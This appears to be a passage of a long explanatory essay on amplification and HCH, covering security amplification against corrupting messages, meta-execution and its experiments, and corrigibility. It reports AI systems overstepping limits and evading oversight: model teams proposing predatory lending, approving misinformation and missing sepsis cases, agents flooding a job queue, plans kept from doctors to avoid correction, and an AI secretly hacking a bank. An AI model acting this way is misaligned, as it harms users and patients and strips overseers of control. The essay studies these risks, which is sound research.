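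But universality concerns only knowledge. Carl would gladly open the gates if he knew about the flood. The extra premise lets the overseer's good values affect the decision, so the overseer must still have good values. Since the overseer in later rounds is itself an amplified group, its good conduct has to come from the earlier steps of the induction.

#### Why nobody has proved it

Christiano's definition is incomplete because he doesn't say exactly what makes an interpretation reasonable. He relies on examples and on the idea that the interpretation must not do the hard work itself. Whether a system counts as universal also depends on whose viewpoint is used. From Christiano's viewpoint, a debate that he judged might count as universal, but one judged by Alice couldn't unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew.

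The hardest computations to check are those that work for reasons nobody can see. Suppose a program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it, and the room contains Alice and Bob. An observer could ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, but the program refers only to atoms. To extract those beliefs, the overseer would have to search for a hypothesis that connects patterns of atoms with people. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than finding the simulation was, but he has no proof, and other successful programs may work in much stranger ways.

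He also doubts that HCH would be universal if its humans could receive arbitrary inputs, because a sufficiently strange message might make a person behave badly. He would restrict them to simple inputs. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of information at once, and a restricted tree would lose that knowledge.

Proofs of what HCH can compute don't show that the human's values pass to the whole. Humans following rule cards could run the dam program and would simply report "open the gates". With a different card, strong HCH could run any particular computable method for reading beliefs out of a program, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any single card would expose every kind of hidden plan.

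### Teams of language models

Developers train language models one at a time to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Since 2026, several research groups have tested whether a team of copies of one model behaves as that model does alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents may lack its members' safety properties and may have dangerous abilities that no member has.

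Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared AI organizations with individual agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in a situation taken from a US government enforcement action. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

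One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of copies proposed finding people in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single copy scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

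Single models refused more often, but this explains only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores across the consulting tasks. With refusals excluded, single models still scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point scale. A language model gave these scores using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so the researchers also asked people who didn't know which kind of system had written each proposal to rate 74 of them. They gave single models an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

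The transcripts show how the ethical goal got lost. Agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting income, did it without considering what the proposal was for. Some agents with a broader role did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a plan that promoted misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

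The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on the 0-to-1 scale) in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

#### Nobody's job

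In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In their AI team, a manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders did one part each. In the sepsis task, the team had to write a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

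The table shows the team's safety score minus that of a single copy of the same model, in percentage points, averaged over about 30 runs of each. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the other.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
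| Opus 4.1 | −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | between −12 and −17 |

A 59-point difference means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other, so a team's good result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained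 the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Neither having the coders review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety goals for the whole system, and to make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change any part. This brought the sepsis scores back to the single-agent range. In the news task, scores came within a few points of the single-agent range for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

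#### How close these teams are to HCH

| | HCH | The software team |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Copies of one human | Nine copies of one model |
| Who splits the task | Anyone who receives a question | The manager |
| Who combines the results | Whoever asked for them | The coders, in shared files |
| What a member can inspect | One question and the replies to it | All the shared files |

HCH does better in the third row because the person who asks a subquestion also reads the reply and has to answer for the result, so somebody at each level is responsible for joining the pieces. It does worse in the last row because most workers in HCH couldn't test the whole system. The coders could have run the whole program and seen which patients it missed, though they often didn't.

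The experiments show that, for some models and tasks, the values of the parts do not pass to the whole. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's induction, because the teams mostly neglected a goal that nobody had assigned rather than secretly searching for ways to deceive people. But the failure is related to his second premise. Shen and colleagues found that teams tried a wider range of methods than single models did, and that constraints tended to disappear when the manager left them out of the subtasks. Together, these effects create an optimisation pressure that no member had alone.

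*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) examines a case less similar to HCH, in which each user had their own agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody. Conflicts of this kind should be less common in HCH, because all its members work on one question for one user.

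Copies of one model or person also have the same habits. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that had to share a job queue each set up a program that requested a place up to 30 times per second. One such program might do little harm, but in one run the agents together made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also tested whether a group knows what its members know, which is close to what universality requires. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only single members knew showed which was right. An agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups of the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17%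 to 36%. These groups did not collectively know what their members knew, although any member could have spoken up at any time. In HCH, a worker who has the decisive fact can report it only in reply to a question.

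## Choosing how much of the task each human sees

A designer could prevent some of these failures by showing every worker more of the task. If the doctor who decides about the last bed reads both patients' files in full, nobody else has to think of the right question to ask. But a long file also leaves room for manipulation. Oskar's nephew might have slipped in forty pages of flattery, threats and clever argument that an AI system wrote to make any reader give his uncle the bed and hide the reason from the hospital. A doctor who saw only one line of the file, such as a blood pressure reading, would be safe from this manipulation but would have very little to base a decision on.

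Saunders (2018) named the two designs in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else on unread.

Saunders thought the first design had advantages, because people who see a whole problem use common sense about what others want and tend to find solutions that others can follow. But the more copies of the overseer there are, the more likely at least one will read something harmful, and one corrupted copy could corrupt the others. The second design reduces this danger, but Saunders thought it no longer fitted the description "AI learns to reason from humans", because humans would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and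 the AI would learn from that.

He also warned that people can easily overrate amplification by confusing the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions. They picture the high-bandwidth version, which is easy to understand and could be tried immediately, and apply Christiano's optimism to it, even though that optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Anyone assessing a proposal should find out which version it uses and count only the arguments for that version.

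### Messages that turn a person

Christiano distinguishes a worker's rare, random failures from failures caused by a message that would persuade any worker who read it. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him vote on every decision and their urges are independent, the chance that at least two feel the urge on a given day is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But voting won't help if all three read the same argument for sabotaging the group and it would convince any of them.

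He calls a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating an *attack*. A model that imitates the person well will probably have the same weakness. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining people or models into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

Christiano proposes splitting questions until the pieces are too simple to be attacks. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k<sub>0</sub> be the complexity at which the group stops splitting questions and answers them. Suppose that k<sub>0</sub> is lower than k<sub>A</sub>, and that the group can split every question above k<sub>0</sub> into simpler ones. Then the group can take in a message as complex as the simplest attack, and each member will still receive only harmless pieces. An attacker therefore needs a more complex message to corrupt the group than to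 corrupt one person. Christiano hopes that if designers build a larger group out of such groups, and repeat this often enough, the simplest attack will become too complex for anyone to find.

The argument also assumes that the group cooperates whenever all its members do, and Yudkowsky's bureaucracy gives us reason to doubt this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a related point about inspecting neural networks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. A single neuron can't be deceptive, because deception depends on how neurons interact, so someone who checked them one at a time would miss it. Each piece has to be harmless by itself and unable to coordinate with the others.

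### How simple is a question?

Christiano defines a question's complexity by how likely he would be to think of it. Suppose someone asks him to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. If μ(Q) is the probability that he picks Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a question he would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

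Half the time, he uses a particular method. He picks a question at random, and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ therefore gets some probability from each of the questions Q₁, Q₂, … that lead to it:

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The 2 is there because he uses this method half the time, and the N because he then chooses among N subquestions.

For Q′ to be simpler than the question Q it came from, μ(Q′) has to be larger than μ(Q). The inequality guarantees this if μ(Q) is at most 1/(2N) of Σ μ(Qᵢ), which means that someone who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1 in 2N chance of guessing the original question. With N = 16, that is 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the question it came from.

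In Christiano's example, somebody asks when a certain event happened, perhaps to find out whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose the original question has a complexity of 40 bits, N is 16, and 64 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion. Then μ(Q′) is more than 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ / 32 = 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity of less than 39 bits. If only four questions lead to it, the lower bound on μ(Q′) falls to 2⁻⁴³, and the subquestion could be more complex than the original.

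In the hospital, "Is 15 more than 3.2?" easily meets the condition, because it could be part of almost any task. "Should a man of 81 give up his bed to a woman of 34?" probably doesn't, because anyone can guess what the hospital is deciding. But a worker can apply their values only to the second question. Christiano's argument guarantees that a piece is simpler only if the worker can't tell what the answer is for, and the same ignorance kept Ruth from noticing that her card was for sinking boats.

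The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a subquestion that people often ask for its own sake may be simple whatever question it came from. Christiano also wrote that there was no way this definition was the right one. He thought a better version would need a way of splitting questions that connects any small set of subquestions to a much larger set of possible original questions.

To estimate how complex a question can safely be, Christiano imagines testing a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher who knows about every problem anyone has thought of. A tester who writes one random question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten testers would need 50 years to write 100 million, although one idea can generate many questions at once. Christiano also guesses that a little deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random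 sampling.

He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and he wasn't sure where in between the attacks would start. These figures are intuitions. He thought people could run the experiment at the lower end, but nobody could test 10³⁰ questions.

Saunders worked out roughly how much a worker could read if the set of permitted messages had one of these sizes.

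| Type of message | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| An image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

With so few possible messages, Alice's team could show each one to a person, write down the answer, and then no longer need the person. So a low-bandwidth overseer can't do anything that a lookup table couldn't. It would matter whether Ruth or Carl had supplied the answers, but not who looked them up afterward.

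### Meta-execution

Christiano designed *meta-execution* to let a group answer a question that none of its members sees in full. As in strong HCH, messages can contain pointers to other messages. The first worker might receive the question "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where [red] and [blue] are pointers that the worker hasn't opened.

The worker can open a pointer, create a copy of the worker, send a message to a copy, or finish by writing a reply. Messages can include pointers that the sender has never opened. Workers use one unit of their budget each time they read or send something, and they must give part of that budget to anyone they ask. The budget for the whole job might be a billion units. The system extracts even the final answer in small pieces, asking for the first character, then for the rest of the text, and so on.

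Suppose a worker fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, the worker learns only that there is a sentence with a certain list of words. One copy of the worker reads "not", another reads "playing", and others work out what the parts mean together, so the group might understand the sentence even though no copy has read the whole phrase. An attacker could still try to get the workers to write the phrase themselves, but this is harder if the workers choose their wording partly at random.

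A bad argument that people find convincing is a more serious problem, since somebody has to judge it. Christiano hoped workers could judge it abstractly, for instance by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without opening everything. A bad argument might still get through if it convinced people, and they examined how it had convinced them and found those steps convincing too, and so on at every level. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example of a wrong argument like this, and he wasn't sure it would count as unreasonable.

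He published the idea in 2016. In a later note, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. A commenter who then searched an alignment research forum found only one passing reference to meta-execution or security amplification in three years.

### A translator who never sees the sentence

Splitting a task can block attacks, but it can also prevent people from using what they know. Dai gives the example of a good translator, who has learned from a huge number of translated sentences to predict one version from the other. She may be able to access this knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing which translation comes to mind, so she can't write it down as rules for other people. In meta-execution nobody reads the whole sentence, so her knowledge is useless.

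Christiano accepts this loss. He expects the translations to get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may not know French at all and only recommend using a dictionary. He calls the human who is left an *impoverished overseer*, who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked how the group would find the meaning of a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's method, the group tries each of the 19 places where the sentence can be cut in two, and considers what the two parts might mean, how plausible those meanings are, and what they could mean together. It then cuts the parts in the same way. There are 1,767,263,190 ways to cut a 20-word sentence down to single words, although a trained model wouldn't need to try them all.

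Dai had chosen the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous. A fluent reader might simply notice the second meaning, but Christiano wasn't sure the group could find it without searching a very large database or going through similar meanings one by one.

A group can sometimes make up for lost knowledge by using a different method. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge can't see. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images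 too. It is much less clear what a judge could check to settle a dispute about whether a letter is cruel.

### From translation to values

Dai argued that people's understanding of each other may be like their understanding of language. To help someone well, we use what we know about that person and about people in general to work out what they mean. We then weigh their request against their other values and their wish to stay in control. We may be able to use much of this knowledge only when we consider the whole situation. If so, splitting the task produces an overseer who takes requests too literally and doesn't realise it, because noticing that a request is ambiguous also requires a good understanding of language.

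Suppose Oskar tells a nurse that he wants to go home. She knows that he lives alone, has asked about the weather twice this morning, and keeps a photograph of a dog by his bed. She guesses that he is worried about the dog and arranges for a neighbour to feed it. A worker who receives only the message "Patient asks to be discharged" will look up the rules on discharge. This worker may care about Oskar as much as the nurse does, but lacks the details needed to guess why he wants to go home.

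Christiano agreed that a small set of simple questions would not be enough to detect ambiguity reliably. He hoped the group would get better at such tasks as it gained computing power and information. It could relearn what its members couldn't contribute, for instance by studying books and recordings or by asking people outside the system. It might store what it learned about a user's values as a large tree of messages, recording what the user cares about in various situations and what might change the user's mind.

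Dai questioned why the workers should do the learning if they contribute little except literal obedience, since designers could train an ordinary model on the same sources. Dai also objected that people outside the system have the same weaknesses as those inside it. The system may manipulate the nurse if it shows her a whole situation, but she can't use what she knows if it shows her only small pieces. Christiano had already granted that using outside information means weighing benefits against risks. He hoped at least to separate this problem from training the AI.

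It is also unclear how the group would learn from a complaint. When a neural network makes a bad translation, training can adjust every part that contributed to the error. In meta-execution the human stays the same, and Dai saw no obvious way to tell which of the many workers had caused the mistake. Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and working backwards, asking at each step how the replies should have differed. Christiano expected to add the complaint to a store of past experience and rely on the group to use it next time. If the nurse reported that Oskar had just wanted someone to feed his dog, her correction would help future patients only if workers who see a few words at a time could recognise a similar case.

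Dai thought the ability to learn values deserved special attention, since the group would need it to make up for other missing abilities. Christiano saw it as one of thousands of human abilities that might be hard to reproduce, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. He accepted that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds if nobody could automate it. He aimed for an AI that could at least discuss this risk sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits.

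### A core of reasoning

The proposal works only if a large enough group of impoverished overseers can be arbitrarily capable. Christiano's term for a set of simple questions that would make this possible is a *core* for reasoning. The designers could record people's answers to these questions in a giant table, and the system could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by using the table often enough.

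If people can reach arbitrary capability by reasoning, some core exists, because it could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. Finding a small core is much harder, and he thinks it probably requires a better understanding of intelligence.

Even a suitable core might be too hard to use in training. Dai pointed out that a model can learn to translate directly from examples, whereas the group might first have to learn linguistics, which could be harder. Predicting a property of a molecule could require the group to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that all the subtasks together must not be much harder to learn than the original task. He thought the group should look for whatever structure lets an ordinary trained model make the prediction. This might include rules of thumb that work for no visible reason, and the designers would need a separate argument that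 these were safe.

Christiano thinks that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy core learned from humans. This is the same estimate he gave Dai in the exchange about "human transistors", because a program could run an explicit core without a human overseer.

Researchers who wrote an explicit core would bring in their own values through choices such as when to consult someone and how to handle conflicting advice. Christiano expected them to write something closer to a procedure that automates how people work out answers to deep philosophical questions, rather than the answers themselves. In that case, the result would also depend on the sources the procedure consults. Other people could at least read the core and object to it.

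A messy core would contain the judgement of the people whose answers the model learned. But those people would have answered a few words at a time, without knowing what their answers were for. Carl and Ruth would give the same answer to "Is 15 more than 3.2?" but perhaps not to "Does it matter if a patient is lonely?", and the system might use the answer to the second question in millions of different decisions. Checking for such cases by hand would be hard, because reading a billion answers at one per second would take almost 32 years.

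### Experiments with people

Saunders noted that if people can't solve a task by splitting it into large pieces, they can't do it with small pieces either. A failed experiment with large pieces can therefore count against both designs, but a successful one doesn't show that small pieces would work.

Ought tested fairly large pieces of a task between September and November 2018, in an experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Ought recruited 103 programmers to work on problems that required both mathematics and code, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of positive whole numbers. Each programmer worked for ten minutes and then passed the code and a page of notes to the next, who had not seen any of the previous work.

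The programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. On one problem, 41 people in a row worked on code with an error in a single line, and none fixed it. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

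Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and players might have improved with practice. Unlike HCH, the relay was a single chain in which everyone could read the whole problem if they had time.

In 2022, the researcher John Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at splitting up problems. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two together. He also repeated a participant's story that, in the relay, one person would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem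 in a single turn.

Dai objected that economists attribute many of a company's inefficiencies to its members' different interests, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. He also expected well-meaning workers to pass on a message if it claimed that the person at the top urgently needed to read it. In a large enough tree, the messages that reached the top would be those best at getting people to pass them on, whether or not they were true. If he is right, an attack could develop without an outside attacker.

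Ought (2020) also tested showing each judge a smaller piece of the task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that might undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step valid.

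The main analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 claims, 24 of them true. The table shows the results with the settings that worked best for each kind of argument.

| What supported the claim | Correct classifications | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 8% |
| Quotes | 65% | 36% |
| Subclaims, each with its own quotes | 69% | 42% |

The judges did better with evidence than without it, but Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. In the last row, the best setting relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. With the median judge and a stricter threshold, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims helped.

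Some of the errors closely resemble the loss Dai predicted. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", but a reader of the whole text could tell they were immature adults. The evidence was spread over a review that might run to 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quote was enough to correct the impression. In another review, one paragraph made clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence did. Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such nuances.

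A 200-character quote contains about 35 words, near the upper end of the range in Saunders's table. Judges often read several quotes at a time, so the pieces were still too large to be safe by Christiano's standard, even though they had already lost the critic's tone.

### Language models with a partial view

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database of their work, so they were much closer to high-bandwidth overseers. Their success doesn't show that workers who see only a few dozen words could have done the same.

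Anthropic's experiment with hidden facts comes closer to measuring the harm from a partial view. Dividing the facts among the agents did much less harm with the best model than with the others, which suggests that better workers can recover much of what is lost by dividing a task. But those agents could discuss the decision freely, and each knew what the group was trying to decide, which Christiano's condition would not normally allow.

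## Checking whether corrigibility survives where values do not

A worker who sees only one line of Oskar's file can do little for him, however kind the worker is, but might still be able to pass on a complaint. This suggests a fallback for the whole system, in which the doctors hold the hospital's values and the system only has to be corrigible, meaning that it reliably leaves the hospital able to notice and correct mistakes.

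### Why control might be easier to preserve

A system can act on the doctors' values only if it judges correctly how they would weigh age, pain, risk and much else. Leaving them in control mostly requires it to avoid certain acts, such as lying to them or blocking their complaints. Christiano calls such acts failures of commission, and thinks designers are much more likely to prevent them than to prevent every mistake about what people want.

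A short list of aims is also easier to agree on. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange to agree on a set of objectives. One term in its upper bound grows with the cube of the number of objectives, so ten times as many objectives make that term a thousand times as large.

Corrigibility leaves room for error too. Christiano argued in 2017 that an agent with slightly wrong values will normally build successors with the same wrong values, so the mistake persists or grows. But in his view, a corrigible agent that misunderstands its user still knows that the user would prefer it to understand better, so it will help correct its own understanding and build successors that understand the user better. Designers would only have to get close enough for this process to start. Christiano called the set of good enough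 starting points a *basin of attraction*.

Suppose a system misjudges 20 of every 100 cases and each round of amplification adds two more errors. If nobody corrects it, it misjudges 40 cases after ten rounds. If the doctors' corrections remove half the errors in each round before the two new ones appear, the count falls from 20 to 12, then 8, then 6, and settles near 4. This assumes that the doctors can see the errors and that the system never resists correction.

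In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano set out his plan in three steps:

1. Make the system reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour.
2. Determine whether, and in what sense, this creates a basin of attraction towards good outcomes.
3. Make the system competent enough to be in the basin.

So he hopes to establish that the basin exists, but does not claim to have done so. Even if it exists, it protects the system's picture of the user's values only as long as the system stays corrigible. The researcher Max Harms makes a stronger claim, that an almost corrigible AI will also help its creators make it fully corrigible.

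### Two innocent questions

Christiano's example shows how a group of well-meaning workers could lose corrigibility by accident, by asking two questions that seem harmless. The group first asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Whoever answers the second question looks for the behavior that scores highest by that description, which is only a guess. A plan scores lower if the user would object and change it, so the highest-scoring plan may be one that the user doesn't hear about in time to object.

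Suppose the hospital's system has to fill all the beds for the coming week. A worker reports that the hospital wants to save as many years of life as possible. There is a 70% chance that the worker is right and a 30% chance that the hospital instead wants to save as many lives as possible. The system can fill the beds and publish the list afterwards, or show the doctors the list first. If the doctors see the list first, they will replace it if the worker was wrong, but the delay subtracts 2 points.

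A list that maximises years scores 100 if years are what matter and 40 if lives are. A list that maximises lives scores 60 if years are what matter and 100 if lives are.

| Plan | Average score if only years count | Average score by what the hospital really wants |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the list afterwards | 100 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 |
| Show the doctors first | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 − 2 = 86 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 98 |

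A worker who receives "The hospital wants to save years of life. What is best?" will use the middle column and choose to publish afterwards. The worker does this because the first worker's guess was passed on as a premise, without the 30% chance of a mistake. The worker need not dislike the doctors or want to deceive anyone. The result is incorrigible optimisation, a search for the best means to an end in which avoiding correction counts as one of the means.

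One commenter suggested that the danger might disappear if the search were mild, or if both questions drew on equally good models of the user. But Christiano thought the second question would never be robustly corrigible, no matter how good the model or how mild the search.

He recommended asking something closer to "If V is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" With this wording, V remains a guess about someone else's values, so the worker uses the right-hand column and shows the doctors the list. The worker now treats the doctors' objections as information about what the hospital wants.

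Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, though. If the first worker were 97% sure, publishing afterwards would score higher, 98.2 to 98, because the doctors' opinion would no longer be worth the delay. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a well-known model of this incentive, the off-switch game, in which a machine that is unsure of its objective gains by letting a human switch it off. The paper conjectures that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled and so would lack this incentive.

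Christiano therefore asks the worker to do more than doubt. If reasoning backwards from V leads the worker to consider stopping some "meddlesome human" from interfering, the worker should recognise that step as bad in itself, however well it scores.

Christiano thinks it is fine to ask which action the user would most likely judge best as a way to learn what the user wants. The question becomes unsafe when the group treats the answer as its decision about what to do.

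### Making toast

The trap can arise even when the question is not about values. Christiano says that if a user wants toast, the group should never ask, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" The fastest way might include disconnecting the smoke alarm, or locking the kitchen so that nobody interrupts. He suggests asking for the fastest way to *corrigibly* make toast, or for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks.

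In the latter version, the worker who devises the method must work out its drawbacks at the same time. If one worker finds the fastest method and another checks it afterwards, the first worker's search has favoured methods whose faults are hard to see. A checker who reads only "Make toast with the kitchen door closed" may find nothing wrong.

Christiano expects that a group that does everything corrigibly will need a larger tree to reach the same level of performance, but he hopes that the trained model will not need much extra capacity.

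### What the human has to know

Christiano concludes from the first example that "being sensible" is not enough for the human. Ruth could answer both questions sensibly and still help keep the doctors uninformed. She has to know which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible and avoid starting them. Christiano can imagine an existing person managing this if they were paranoid enough, but he expects it to go well only if researchers first make progress on the theory. In 2018, he said he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do.

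In one respect, corrigibility suits a rule-following overseer better than values do. Alice's team could write "Show the doctors every list before filling a bed" on a card in a manual without settling whether age matters. If Carl follows the card as exactly as Ruth does, the doctors keep the same control. But someone has to include that rule, and the cards in Hubinger's proofs contain nothing like it. Those cards implement whatever program their writer chose, including one that searches for plans nobody will notice in time.

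Eric Langlois doubted that anyone could write a complete set of such rules. Langlois was responding to *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that amplification was doomed. Langlois argued that the human would be tempted to ask what an action would lead to and how good that outcome would be, then repeat this for other actions. Together, these questions form a search, which fails if the human misjudges some of the outcomes. Langlois thought that specifying rules to prevent such failures would be as hard for amplification as for any other system.

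A ban on certain wordings would not be enough. Langlois also noted that meta-execution, in which workers handle pointers to text they haven't read, can carry out any computation. Someone might therefore write an input that makes the group run a search even though no worker asks what is "best". Saunders added that showing each worker less could make such inputs harder for the group to detect.

Even a perfect card has to specify whom the system keeps in control. If Alice's team writes "Show every list to the duty manager", the system may defer faithfully to the manager and never consult the doctors, let alone Oskar. If only Alice's team may change the card, the hospital is in control only where the team allows it. A reader of a proposal can tell who is in control by looking for the person whose objection changes what the system does, who may not be the person described as the user.

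### The bank robbery

Suppose a user tells an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that the user thinks this is wrong. Dai asked whether this mistake counts as incorrigible.

Saunders distinguished two senses of corrigibility. A system has *intent corrigibility* if it never deliberately works towards bad outcomes. It has *consequence corrigibility* if its actions actually leave people in control, which also takes skill and some luck. Saunders thought amplification needed guarantees of intent corrigibility even in the worst case. For consequence corrigibility, good average performance would have to be enough, because no system with limited knowledge can guarantee the results of everything it does.

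Christiano regarded the hacking as a failure of competence, in which the AI was trying to help but was wrong about what the user would accept. He would call the AI incorrigible if it had left no trace because it knew the user would otherwise object, or if it had cut back its usual ways of asking for feedback. He expected a competent system to avoid this mistake, and didn't think the mistake was serious enough to push the system out of the basin.

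Saunders disagreed and considered it a failure of intent. In his view, the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised it too hard. To avoid this, the AI needed the general knowledge that rough models give bad results when pushed to extremes, not knowledge of what the user thinks about banks. It could also have asked the user.

He changed the story to illustrate a failure of consequences. In the new version, the user doesn't mind the hacking but doesn't want to go to prison. The AI underestimates the police, who catch it, and the user ends up in prison with no control over anything.

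The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on a claim that a scheme is corrigible. Under Christiano's definition, the system could rob a bank and still count as corrigible if it would tell the user when asked and stop when told. Saunders's definition also requires the designers to show that the workers never optimise a rough guess too hard, in the way that the workers who filled the beds did.

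On either definition, an AI can have good intentions towards the user without being corrigible. Christiano's example is an AI that pursues a person's long-term values so effectively that it temporarily takes away the person's power to grow faster and keep the person safe. He would call this AI aligned but not corrigible.

### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Dai originally argued that the workers could not learn corrigibility safely. Keeping a user in control, like translating, depends on knowledge that people may be able to use only when they see a whole situation. If a model learns from people who see whole situations, a harmful message might corrupt those people, and the model would learn a corrupted idea of corrigibility. If it learns from an impoverished overseer, it never gets most of the knowledge.

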